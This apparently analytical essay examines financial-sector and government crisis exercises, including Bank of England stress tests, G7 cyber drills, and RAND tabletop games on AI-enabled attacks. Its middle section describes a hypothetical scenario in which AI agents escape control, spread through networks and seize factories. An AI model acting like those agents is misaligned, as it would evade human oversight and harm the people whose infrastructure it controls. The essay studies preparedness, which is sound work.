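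SIMEX 24 simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart. Banks have to coordinate a restart because the first one back cannot send payments to banks that are still down. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announced the exercise but gave no findings, so a reader cannot tell whether the participants restored services in a workable order. The organisers planned to use the findings to develop the sector's collective response, according to Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024).

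SIMEX 26, held in October 2026, rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank had launched a stress test with a matching scenario in April and plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. The two work well together because a simulation lets organisers watch firms coordinate under pressure, while a slower test gives firms time to trace which of their services depend on the provider, either directly or through other suppliers.

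A real cloud failure happened in the same month, on 20 October, when a power fault at a Google data centre near London disrupted Revolut, Lloyds and HSBC, according to Mint's *Google Cloud services recover after London data centre power outage disrupts Revolut*. Some Revolut customers could not withdraw cash or transfer money. Most services recovered after about six hours, so the outage did not test whether the banks could manage for days without Google.

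The outage also affected organisations outside finance. A video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed for the whole morning, and a vegetable delivery company could not download its orders, according to IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026). In a longer outage, customers like these might compete with banks for the provider's engineers and spare computers. An exercise for the financial sector could easily miss that competition, just as each bank's separate test left out the other nine banks.

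Clearing houses have rehearsed a similar problem of shared capacity. In November 2025, 38 of them around the world simultaneously simulated the default of the same imaginary member, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international* (2026). After a real default, a clearing house often auctions the failed member's trades to its other members. A clearing house that rehearses alone can assume that those members' traders are free to bid. When dozens hold auctions at once, the same traders may have to value and bid for several sets of trades in a few hours.

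The format of each exercise limits what its organisers can learn:

| Exercise | What organisers could observe | What they could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide scenario, 2023–24 | Where firms' plans contradicted one another | Whether firms would follow those plans with real money at stake |
| Cyber stress test, 2024 | How firms expected a settlement outage to affect them and others | Whether their staff could disconnect and reconnect systems in time |
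| SIMEX 24 | How firms and authorities coordinated a shutdown and restart | Whether all the real systems would restart together |
| SIMEX 26 and the linked stress test | How firms coordinate without a cloud provider, and what they expect the loss to do | How fast a real provider would recover, and whom it would help first |
| Clearing-house drill, 2025 | Whether clearing houses and members could handle many defaults at once | What traders would bid in a real panic |

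### A shared model that stays online

Most of these scenarios involve a failure that people would notice quickly, as they did the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of these organisations had little in common except that they used the software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, cited the Financial Conduct Authority's findings on the outage when it advised financial firms to consider including crucial suppliers in their tests.

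An AI model's failure can be much harder to see. Suppose the ten banks all rent the same model to screen payments for fraud. Each bank normally rejects about 100 of its 20,000 daily payments, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about ten. One night the supplier updates the model, which starts to reject some wage payments as well. The next day, each bank rejects 120 payments. A bank would see a number that high by chance about once every five weeks, so nobody raises the alarm.

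Total rejections across the ten banks have risen from 1,000 to 1,200. If the banks' numbers varied independently, a total this high would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a billion, so anyone who could see the combined figure would know that something had changed.

Real data would be less clear, because fraudsters often attack several banks in the same week. A single bank would become suspicious after several days of high rejections, but it would not know whether the cause was the model, its own systems or a new wave of fraud. It could find out by comparing its figures with those of banks that use a different model. If their rejections had not risen, the shared model would be the likely cause. Each day of delay would leave 200 legitimate payments blocked across the ten banks.

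A small incident during the Google outage suggests how confusing such a failure could be for customers. IBTimes UK reports that one woman could not see a transfer from a relative, and the app's automated assistant told her that no incoming payments were pending. The assistant was still working, but its answer made it harder for her to find out where the money was.

Organisers rehearsing the fraud-screening failure should not tell participants about it in advance. They could give each bank its own figures and a few customer complaints, then time how long it takes someone to contact another bank or the supplier. Some banks should use a different model so that participants can compare results between models. The organisers could also see whether participants use existing channels. British finance has a Cyber Collaboration Centre that analyses incidents for the whole sector, and in July 2026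 the Bank of England opened a forum where firms and authorities share information about frontier AI. A bank with slightly too many rejected payments might not think of either, because the problem doesn't look like a cyberattack.

Once the banks found the fault, each would have a reason to wait for the others before turning off the model, because fraudsters could concentrate on a bank that turned it off alone. If all ten turned it off together, they might all need the same rival model, or the same agency's human reviewers, who could perhaps serve three of them. A bank that tested only its own fallback would discover neither problem. The Bank's 2027 test of a frontier AI scenario could include such a failure, although its announced focus is cyberattacks and the disruption they cause.

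### Missing participants and untested answers

A joint exercise can miss a joint failure if too few institutions take part. If only three of the ten banks had accepted the supervisor's invitation, the back-up supplier would have served all three and the exercise would have succeeded. The supervisor might then have become more confident, even though the same seven banks were still at risk.

Participation in the Bank of England's cyber and operational stress tests is voluntary. The Bank invites important firms in rotation, and they identify their own lessons and fixes. Firms may speak more freely under these terms, but those that decline could have the information needed to spot a shared failure. The G7 report adds that the sample may leave out foreign firms that matter in a market but fall outside the supervisors' reach. The sample in the 2023–24 exercise was also weighted towards large firms.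 Most banks said they would protect their larger and preferred clients if they had to cut lending, so the participants may have found it easier to borrow than other firms would.

International exercises can include more countries and still leave out firms. The G7's exercise in May 2026 simulated a cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries. The participants were finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and market authorities, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). They could learn whether officials would share information and agree on what to tell the public, but not, from each other, how long a bank or a cloud company would take to restore its systems.

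Leaving AI suppliers out of an exercise would matter most if the institutions shared a model. The Business Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, warned in August 2026 that finance's dependence on a few technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole system. The Bank of England plans to let institutions it does not regulate join its stress tests as observers and advisers. An observer from an AI company could explain how its model works. But in a real failure the company would also decide whether to restore an older version of the model, which customers to help first and what to tell them. If facilitators invent those decisions, the exercise cannot show whether the company would make them in time, or whether the banks could cope with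 them.

British regulators may eventually be able to ask the back-up supplier directly how many banks it has promised to rescue. Once the Treasury designates a supplier as critical to finance, they can oversee the services it provides to financial firms. Asking the supplier would be cheaper than an exercise and more reliable than ten separate assurances, but it only works if somebody recognises the supplier as critical before it fails.

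Even if every relevant institution took part, the organisers would still be relying on what firms say about themselves. The G7 report notes that firms may check their answers to a non-binding exercise less carefully than the figures they must report by law. The Bank of England also accepts that in a real crisis banks might be more cautious about buying bonds than they claimed.

The banks' statement that they would refuse clients more repo is fairly convincing, because they had little reason to exaggerate this to their regulators. Their statement that they would borrow £20 billion from the Bank of England during the fortnight deserves less trust. The Bank wants them to use its lending facilities this way, but in past crises banks have sometimes avoided such loans for fear of looking weak. If they did so again, they would have less cash to lend, and funds could find it even harder to get repo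 than the exercise suggested.

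## What exercises about AI have found and how far they can anticipate events

The banks and funds in the Bank of England's exercise could base their answers on earlier market crises. Officials who rehearse an AI-related shock have few real cases to draw on, so they depend much more on the scenario. If they struggle, the cause may be a weakness in their government or an invented detail of the scenario.

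### Three cabinets and a model called FlowGPT

RAND Europe's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe's partners were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers during an AI-enabled cybersecurity crisis. The designers drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. They used RAND's "Day After" method, in which players respond to a crisis, hear how it has developed and then respond again.

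In the first turn, criminals are using a frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, which gives ministers some influence over the company. But if they act against it, they admit that they failed to govern it properly, and they face the political and economic consequences of acting against a strategic asset.

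In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Ministers lose their influence because criminals can switch to it, and no company can recall the copies they have downloaded.

The officials playing struggled to agree on whether they were in a crisis. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and nobody had agreed how fast or widespread AI-enabled attacks would have to be to count as a national emergency. The officials spent time debating this that they could have spent responding.

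Participants also had no reliable way to judge for themselves how dangerous the model was, so they relied on whatever assessments the developer volunteered, which might have been biased. Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on vital systems. Another question was whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted countries or with many, including potential adversaries. A small group is more likely to keep a secret, but criminals could use the same model against the countries left out.

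Players also discussed how to use the attention, money and political will that a crisis brings to make lasting preparations. Similarly, Manchester's emergency services got their shared radio channel after a bombing.

These discussions produced several priorities. Governments should agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. The health ministry, for instance, might alert the cabinet once five hospitals had turned ambulances away, without waiting for proof that criminals had used AI. Governments also need to systematically review how exposed their own systems and critical infrastructure are, because agencies without such a review could not decide what to protect first. They need technical experts who can evaluate a model independently, and a dependable flow of information from developers. Governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain that information.

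Players also prioritised specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which they thought would be more useful than broad warnings or silence. They wanted international arrangements with allies that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

### Other games about advanced AI

RAND had used the same method in the United States a year earlier, with a more extreme scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. RAND expects the American government to make much of its policy on very advanced AI in response to particular incidents, so it wanted to learn what officials would need when one occurred. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the officials who advise the president on national security.

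In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries suffer similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories.

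The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

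In all four runs, players also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to disconnect them, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They pointed out that any shutdown would need help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad. In two of the runs, players worried that building off switches into so many products would create security and civil-rights problems.

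The mix of players limits what these results show about the American government. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. Somebody in government might know how to shut down a port's cranes even if an analyst does not. The European exercises are better evidence on this point because their players were senior officials.

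An earlier American series focused more narrowly on security incidents involving AI systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its two tabletop exercises in 2024. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies, federal agencies and international partners worked out what information they could share and where their response plans fell short. CISA turned the lessons into a draft playbook for working together, then tested it in the second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. British pandemic planners, by contrast, rarely tested a change in their next exercise. A discussion can show that a playbook is clear and complete, but not that a company's lawyers will let it share data during an attack.

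Two other games cover years instead of days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a tabletop exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and AI systems. In Intelligence Rising, teams lead states and companies that compete to develop advanced AI, and its facilitators have reported that such races tend to be destabilising. AI becomes more capable during both games, but RAND told its American players to assume that technology and world politics had changed little, apart from the events in the story. The longer games are better suited to exploring where competition could lead, while RAND's is better suited to finding out what a government would lack in a crisis next year.

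### What players found and what designers wrote

Some findings from the European exercises followed almost inevitably from the scenario's design. The designers made the government a backer of FlowGPT, so ministers had to weigh the embarrassment of acting against it. If a foreign company had owned FlowGPT, ministers would have faced less embarrassment but also had less influence. The exercise can show how officials handle that dilemma, but not how likely they are to face it.

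Although the designers invented the attacks, the missing crisis threshold concerns the three countries' real crisis plans. If the officials had known of an agreed threshold, they could have applied it. Anyone with access to the plans can check whether they contain one.

The same check works for other findings:

| Finding | What the designers supplied | What somebody could check outside the exercise |
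|---|---|---|
| Acting against a state-backed developer is costly | The government's support for FlowGPT | Which AI companies the government funds, and on what terms |
| An open-weight rival removes the government's leverage | The rival's release and its weak safeguards | How capable current open-weight models are |
| Nobody has agreed when attacks become a national crisis | The pace and scale of the attacks | Whether any crisis plan contains a threshold |
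| Agencies cannot tell which systems to protect first | Attacks at a scale that forced a choice | Whether the agencies have a recent review of exposed systems |
| Ministers depend on the developer's account of the risk | A developer that decides what to share | Whether any public body can test the model |
| International negotiations are too slow | The speed of the crisis | How long comparable agreements have taken |
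| The American players need to know who attacked | An attacker whose identity the designers withheld | How long investigators have taken to trace real attacks |

One of these gaps, the lack of independent technical capacity, also exists outside the exercises. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, argues that Europe has legal authority over AI but no trusted body that can evaluate sensitive frontier models, whereas the UK built its institute to do this. The players who asked for such capacity were therefore not just reacting to the script. But the British institute helped to run the exercises, so at least one organiser must already have known about the need. The exercises may have taught the officials something important that others already knew.

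Repeating an exercise does not remove the influence of its script. The question of who was attacking dominated all four American runs because the designers withheld the attacker's identity each time. Every group also discussed shutting down digital systems, which the scenario already had the government considering. The players contributed more by working out that the responses to different attackers were incompatible, and that they had no usable list of what to disconnect. Repetition strengthens findings like these, because each new group could have brought an answer that the others lacked.

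RAND's questions influenced the American results too. The researchers wanted to know what issues players had to resolve, what capabilities they wanted and what plans were needed. Notetakers recorded both the capabilities players asked for and those the discussion implied. People facing a catastrophe with too few tools will nearly always list many more they want. The exercise could not show that the government would respond well if it had them.

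In a wargame played by an AI model, a few written lines changed how often war broke out. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, had the model play the leaders of two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. They varied only the short description of each leader's goals and ran each version 20 times. Fighting broke out once when both leaders wanted to avoid war at all costs, four times when one was willing to fight, and 14 times when both were. A designer has less control over human players, who have their own knowledge and opinions, but still chooses their roles, the information they are given and the decisions they must make.

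The same software also played HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants randomly draw an AI incident and then a series of injects. Random draws make it harder for an organiser to lead players towards a favourite conclusion, though someone still has to write the incidents. Software can finish a game in under a minute, while people take 20 minutes or more, so a designer could quickly see how much the script affects the result. Running the game in software would not reveal, for example, that a real ministry's lawyer doubts the duty director's powers.

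### What authorities plan

The next exercises are mostly about finance. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI, according to The Indian Express. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned that week that an AI-enabled attack on a financial institution's critical service could undermine confidence. The G7's finance authorities will develop the simulations, test their protocols and use the results to revise their manuals. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the simulation.

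*Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that cites the Financial Times, describes two possible scenarios for the G7's planned exercises for banks. In one, attackers use AI to strengthen a cyberattack, and in the other they attack the infrastructure that AI depends on. A person familiar with the talks compared the exercises to testing a pilot's reactions in a flight simulator. The comparison overstates how realistic the exercises can be, because engineers know how an aircraft behaves when an engine fails and can build that into the simulator, but nobody has comparable data on a large AI-enabled attack on the banks.

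But the G7 does have an established procedure to test. In April 2024, 23 of its financial authorities and some private companies rehearsed a large cyberattack on financial institutions in every G7 country, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector*. The authorities have since exercised together again. The AI exercises will be most informative if they change the assumptions used in the earlier ones, such as how many attacks happen at once and how much time officials have between them.

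British authorities planned an exercise for December 2026 to examine how they would coordinate their responses to several frontier AI incidents at once, Business Quarter reports. No public report of the exercise had appeared by early December, so it is not yet evidence for or against the views in this debate. The European findings suggest two problems observers should look for. Officials who have not agreed on a threshold for treating separate incidents as one crisis may spend the first hour deciding whether three incidents qualify. If they have not reviewed which systems are exposed, they may also send the same few specialists to whichever bank calls first.

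The Bank of England's 2027 stress test, which will include a frontier AI scenario, is more ambitious. It will examine how disruption could affect financial stability and how firms, separately and together, would restore their services. The Bank confirmed the scenario in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, five weeks after Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that it was still considering stress tests on AI.

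Firms have reason to take part, as 88% of those that replied in research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank is also updating its CBEST security tests to help them keep up with what attackers can do, but a stress test takes much longer from launch to publication.

### How fast a scenario goes out of date

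Critics can object that AI changes too quickly for these exercises to work. By the time organisers have written a scenario, recruited participants and published the findings, the technology in the scenario may be obsolete.

METR, a research organisation, measures AI models' abilities by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

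The Bank of England launched its current stress test, on the loss of a cloud provider, in April 2026 and will publish the findings in summer 2027, about 15 months later. If AI agents' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 4.2 times in that period, growing roughly 18-fold. If a designer had given the attackers an AI agent that could do two hours of a skilled person's work, a similar agent could do about 36 hours' worth by publication, nearly a full working week.

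The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) shortened its estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89 after it updated its set of tasks and remeasured the same models. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. Its figures appear to cover cyber tasks, which are closer to the subject of most AI exercises.

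| Doubling time | Doublings in 15 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.9 | About 4-fold |
| 4.7 months | 3.2 | About 9-fold |
| 3.6 months | 4.2 | About 18-fold |
| 89 days | 5.1 | About 35-fold |

Even a fourfold change could make a scenario unrealistic if it depends on what an attacker's software can do unaided. But these figures don't mean that attacks would become four or 18 times as harmful. METR (2026) also warns that time horizons are imprecise. It estimated one model's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

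Success on tests may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice. On Naam's reading, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. METR's own recent tests found weaknesses in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful.

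These doubts apply less to cyberattacks than to other scenarios. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on them by trial and error. Breaking into a system is such a task, since the attempt either works or fails. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury judge in a joint statement that current frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. A scenario in which attackers have only the abilities of good human hackers is therefore already out of date.

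Changes in real attacks can make an exercise's planning assumptions outdated. An exercise in 2018 could reasonably have assumed that firms had at least a day to install a fix after a software flaw became public. According to IMF figures in the LB.ua report, attackers struck before or on the day of disclosure in only about 20% of cases that year. The share rose to roughly half in 2025 and more than 70% in 2026. The figures do not show how much of this increase was due to AI, but the same assumption would now be wrong in most cases.

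RAND set the scenarios in its American exercise 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that vulnerabilities would be much like today's. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 10-fold to 32-fold over that period. The assumption about vulnerabilities let people play without preparation, but it makes the exercise a poor guide to how quickly agents could spread or how well a particular defence would hold.

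Attention to AI risks can shift even faster than AI capabilities. Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that experts thought could offer new ways to find and exploit security flaws, in the same month that the Bank of England launched its cloud test. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank will not include frontier AI in its stress test until 2027.

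The cloud scenario has nevertheless remained relevant. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that outages at Google and Microsoft that autumn led the Bank to repeat that financial institutions should not rely on a single provider of critical software. The scenario's designers had chosen a dependence that would matter whatever caused the provider to fail, so they did not need to predict what any AI model could do.

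### What stays useful for longer

Defenders of exercises reply that roles, thresholds and contacts go out of date more slowly than technical details. Even when the software flaw in her exercise no longer matters and criminals have better models, the ministry's duty director will still need the authority to disconnect a hospital.

The European exercises tested this reply in a small way. When the open-weight model appeared, the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer lost most of its value, and so did any plan that relied on that influence. An agreed threshold, a review of exposed systems, or practical advice for hospitals would have been just as useful after the release as before.

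The European exercises exposed much the same gaps as the American one had about a year earlier, although AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at METR's current rate. In both, players lacked a quick way to analyse a model, a clear picture of which infrastructure was most exposed and a plan agreed in advance. The results are not independent, because RAND used the same method both times and each scenario began with cyberattacks. They still lend more support to the view that what governments lack depends less on the newest model than on work they have not yet done.

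The Bank of England's older tests, which used a different method, support the same conclusion. In 2022 the Bank asked firms to model a disruption that corrupted data in a British retail payments system. The main lessons were that firms should look for another way to send a missed payment and also plan to limit the harm it causes, for instance by giving customers credit, and that the industry needed people and procedures to coordinate its response. These lessons don't depend on how the data became corrupted, so a bank could also apply them if an AI agent had caused the damage.

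The delay before publication also matters less to firms that take part. Participants in the Bank's 2024 test supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond, so they could start fixing problems before the findings came out in July 2025. Other firms had to wait for the published findings, and by then the technical details would have been older.

British pandemic exercises are an extreme example of findings that stay relevant for years. Lessons from 2003 about protective equipment and social care still applied in 2020, mainly because officials had not acted on them.

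Some thresholds and contacts go out of date quickly. If the ministry defined a crisis as 50 AI-enabled attacks in a week, there might be that many in an ordinary week a year later. A threshold based on harm, such as the number of hospitals turning patients away, would not need revising whenever criminals got a better tool. A list of contacts at today's leading AI companies could fail as soon as attackers adopted a model from somewhere else. Roughly this happened to the players in Europe.

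Recovery plans may stay useful the longest, because restoring a hospital's records from a clean backup is much the same job whether a person or an AI model destroyed them. Financial authorities have been putting more weight on recovery. In August 2026 the chair of the Financial Stability Board called on institutions to have robust response and recovery capabilities (FSB, 2026). Two months later a deputy governor of the Bank of England said that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-enabled attacks, and that the Bank was working with them on ways to recover from severe ones, The Indian Express reports.

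The reply is weakest when AI creates a new kind of emergency instead of a faster version of an old one. Britain's influenza exercises left it without a plan for mass testing or a lockdown, and an exercise about criminals who misuse a model could leave a similar gap. Police can arrest criminals and a government can bargain with a hostile state, but in the second turn of Robot Insurgency the players faced agents that did not communicate and had no known aims. The players asked for experts who could explain what aims such a system might have. A clear chain of command would have settled who should decide, but the players still would not have known how to stop the agents.

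## Does a good performance justify confidence?

The health ministry's players handled their second exercise easily. How far that should reassure anyone depends on what a good performance proves.

False confidence is a stronger belief in one's readiness than the evidence supports. A ministry that is confident for poor reasons has false confidence even if it happens to handle the next attack well.

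A good performance can create unjustified confidence in three groups. Participants may feel readier than they are because they remember a day when everything worked. Leaders who did not attend may hear that the exercise took place and treat it as a test the institution passed, much as Matt Hancock took comfort from the existence of the flu board. Outsiders such as regulators, investors and voters may also relax their demands, as Clarke argued they did when oil companies showed them plans for enormous spills.

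### What a pass is worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that 40 of 100 institutions are ready for the shock in a scenario and 60 are not. A ready institution passes the exercise 90% of the time, since even good teams have bad days. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an institution which passed is ready:

P(ready | pass) = P(pass | ready) × P(ready) ÷ P(pass)

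Whether a good performance justifies confidence depends heavily on how often unready institutions pass. They pass the easy exercise below 70% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time.

| | Easy exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Ready institutions that pass | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Unready institutions that pass | 42 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Chance that an institution which passed is ready | 36 of 78, or 46% | 36 of 48, or 75% |
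| Chance that an institution which failed is ready | 4 of 22, or 18% | 4 of 52, or 8% |

Before the exercise, an institution chosen at random had a 40% chance of being ready. Passing the easy exercise raises that only to 46%, while passing the hard one raises it to 75%. Failing is informative in both cases, and an institution that fails an easy exercise learns much more than one that passes it.

The same arithmetic shows why leaders should not treat a completed exercise as a passed test. If every institution that turns up completes the exercise, ready and unready ones are equally likely to do so, and the probability that an institution is ready stays at 40%.

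Real shocks may also differ from the scenario. Suppose that only 30% of them resemble it, and that a pass leaves the chance of being ready for a shock of any other kind at 40%. After a pass in the hard exercise, the overall chance that the institution is ready for the next shock is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 40%, or about 50%. After a pass in the easy one, it is about 42%.

That assumption understates the value of exercises, because knowing who makes decisions helps in many kinds of emergency. But the share of AI-related shocks that resemble the exercise scenario could be well below 30%, and it could shrink after the exercise as criminals get better models.

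Nobody knows how often unready institutions pass, because often only a crisis reveals which ones were unready. Federal Reserve (2026) reported, for example, that all 32 banks in the US central bank's June 2026 annual stress test stayed above their minimum capital requirements in a scenario that included 10% unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision of banks, said the results underscored the strength of the banking system. They may well do so, but all 32 would also have passed a test too easy to identify weak banks. The estimated losses and fall in capital are more useful than the pass, because outsiders can judge whether they are believable. In the scenario, the banks lost $708 billion on loans, yet their capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

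### How ready participants feel

In November 2025, about 1,000 people from financial firms, public agencies and other organisations took part in Quantum Dawn VIII, the latest in a series of exercises that SIFMA, an American trade association for securities firms, has run since 2011. In the scenario, a Category 5 hurricane struck near New Jersey, flooding data centres and keeping staff out of their offices. Somebody cut a transatlantic communications cable, and a ransomware attack led a clearing house to disconnect itself. A foreign state then claimed responsibility for the cable and the ransomware.

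According to SIFMA (2026), nearly two-thirds of participants said they were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. But only 35% reported that essential staff had the credentials they would need to reach their workplaces during a regional emergency, and an existing scheme for issuing them was closing. This gap matters in the scenario the exercise described, because power cuts and a severed cable make remote work harder, and flooded equipment needs somebody on site to shut it down or replace it.

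If the same people answered both questions, then even if everyone with credentials was highly confident, close to 30% of participants must have been highly confident without reporting any. They may have been thinking of other strengths, such as contacting employees, and firms with offices in several regions may need fewer credentials. Participants' confidence also varied sensibly from one problem to another. They were less comfortable with the cable cut and the clearing house than with the storm, and they had not fully mapped the suppliers they depended on or done much testing with other firms.

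SIFMA describes the industry's self-confidence as "healthy". Its after-action report gives no measure of how well any firm performed, so readers cannot tell whether that confidence was excessive. SIFMA also represents many of the firms it describes, although it did publish the gaps.

To find out whether exercises create false confidence, researchers would need to measure participants' confidence and performance together, before and after an exercise. Few have done so. The available studies mostly come from medicine, often involve students or trainees, and do not follow participants into a real emergency.

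In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021), eighteen trainee emergency doctors spent an hour working through a disaster on a large map, sharing out a limited supply of ambulances and ventilators, with a short lecture before and after. On average, their confidence that they could manage a similar incident rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their scores on eight knowledge questions rose only from 63% to 64%.

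This is only weak evidence of false confidence. Twenty-two doctors answered the first survey, some of whom may not have attended the exercise, and only 13 answered the second. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each doctor's answers across the two. Multiple-choice questions may also miss what a tabletop exercise teaches, such as how to divide up jobs. A doctor who has practised that has some reason to feel more confident, even if she knows no more about triage.

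*Effect of a Simulated Activity on Student Ability, Preparedness, and Confidence* covers a routine task, prescribing contraceptives, instead of a disaster, but it compares students' feelings with their scores more directly. The share of pharmacy students who were confident about each step of the process rose from under 60% before the exercise to over 80% afterwards. Yet the correlation between confidence and scores was below 0.2, so confidence accounted for less than 4% of the differences in scores. Of the 17 students who scored under 80%, six (35%) said their school's training had prepared them, compared with 29% of all the students. Weak students were at least as likely as others to feel prepared, so feeling prepared was almost useless as evidence of ability.

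Instructors sometimes see problems that participants miss. *Designing and Implementing a Simulation-Based Pediatric Trauma Training Program* reports that more than 80% of participants felt able to teach the course on their own, while only a minority of their instructors agreed. The instructors may have had strict standards, but they had also watched participants make mistakes with tourniquets, breathing devices and drug doses.

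Rising confidence is not always a bad sign. In *Sort, Assess, Life-Saving Intervention, Triage With Drone Assistance in Mass Casualty Simulation*, participants triaged only 52% of casualties correctly, and their average confidence rose from three to five out of ten, which is modest even given that accuracy. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a programme in which the triage decisions and confidence of 140 final-year nursing students both improved.

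People can also judge one part of their performance fairly and miss a failure in another. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live exercise with 91 simulated casualties at a hospital in Heidelberg. Immediately afterwards, staff rated their own teamwork at about 80% of the maximum score. But doctors had placed eight patients with immediately life-threatening injuries in a less urgent group.

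The paper's summary gives this error as 11.6% of the most urgent cases, but that figure is eight out of all 69 patients whose movements the researchers tracked. If about 30% of those patients were in the most urgent group, as the organisers had planned for the whole exercise, the doctors underestimated nearly four in ten of the most urgent cases. The staff may still have been right about their teamwork, since a team can cooperate well and misjudge injuries. A hospital director who saw only the teamwork score would have missed the more dangerous problem.

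These results apply only roughly to exercises about AI. An instructor can immediately show a trainee that a tourniquet is too loose, but the ministry's duty director may never learn whether her decision about an imaginary AI model would have worked. That probably makes false confidence more likely, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Stress tests that reassured wrongly

Stress tests provide harder evidence, because some institutions that passed them soon met a real crisis.

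Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages made by American lenders, and in mid-2008 their holdings and guarantees totaled about $5.2 trillion. From 2002, their regulator tested every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. In a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met this standard. Based on the capital they reported, both companies comfortably passed the test for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

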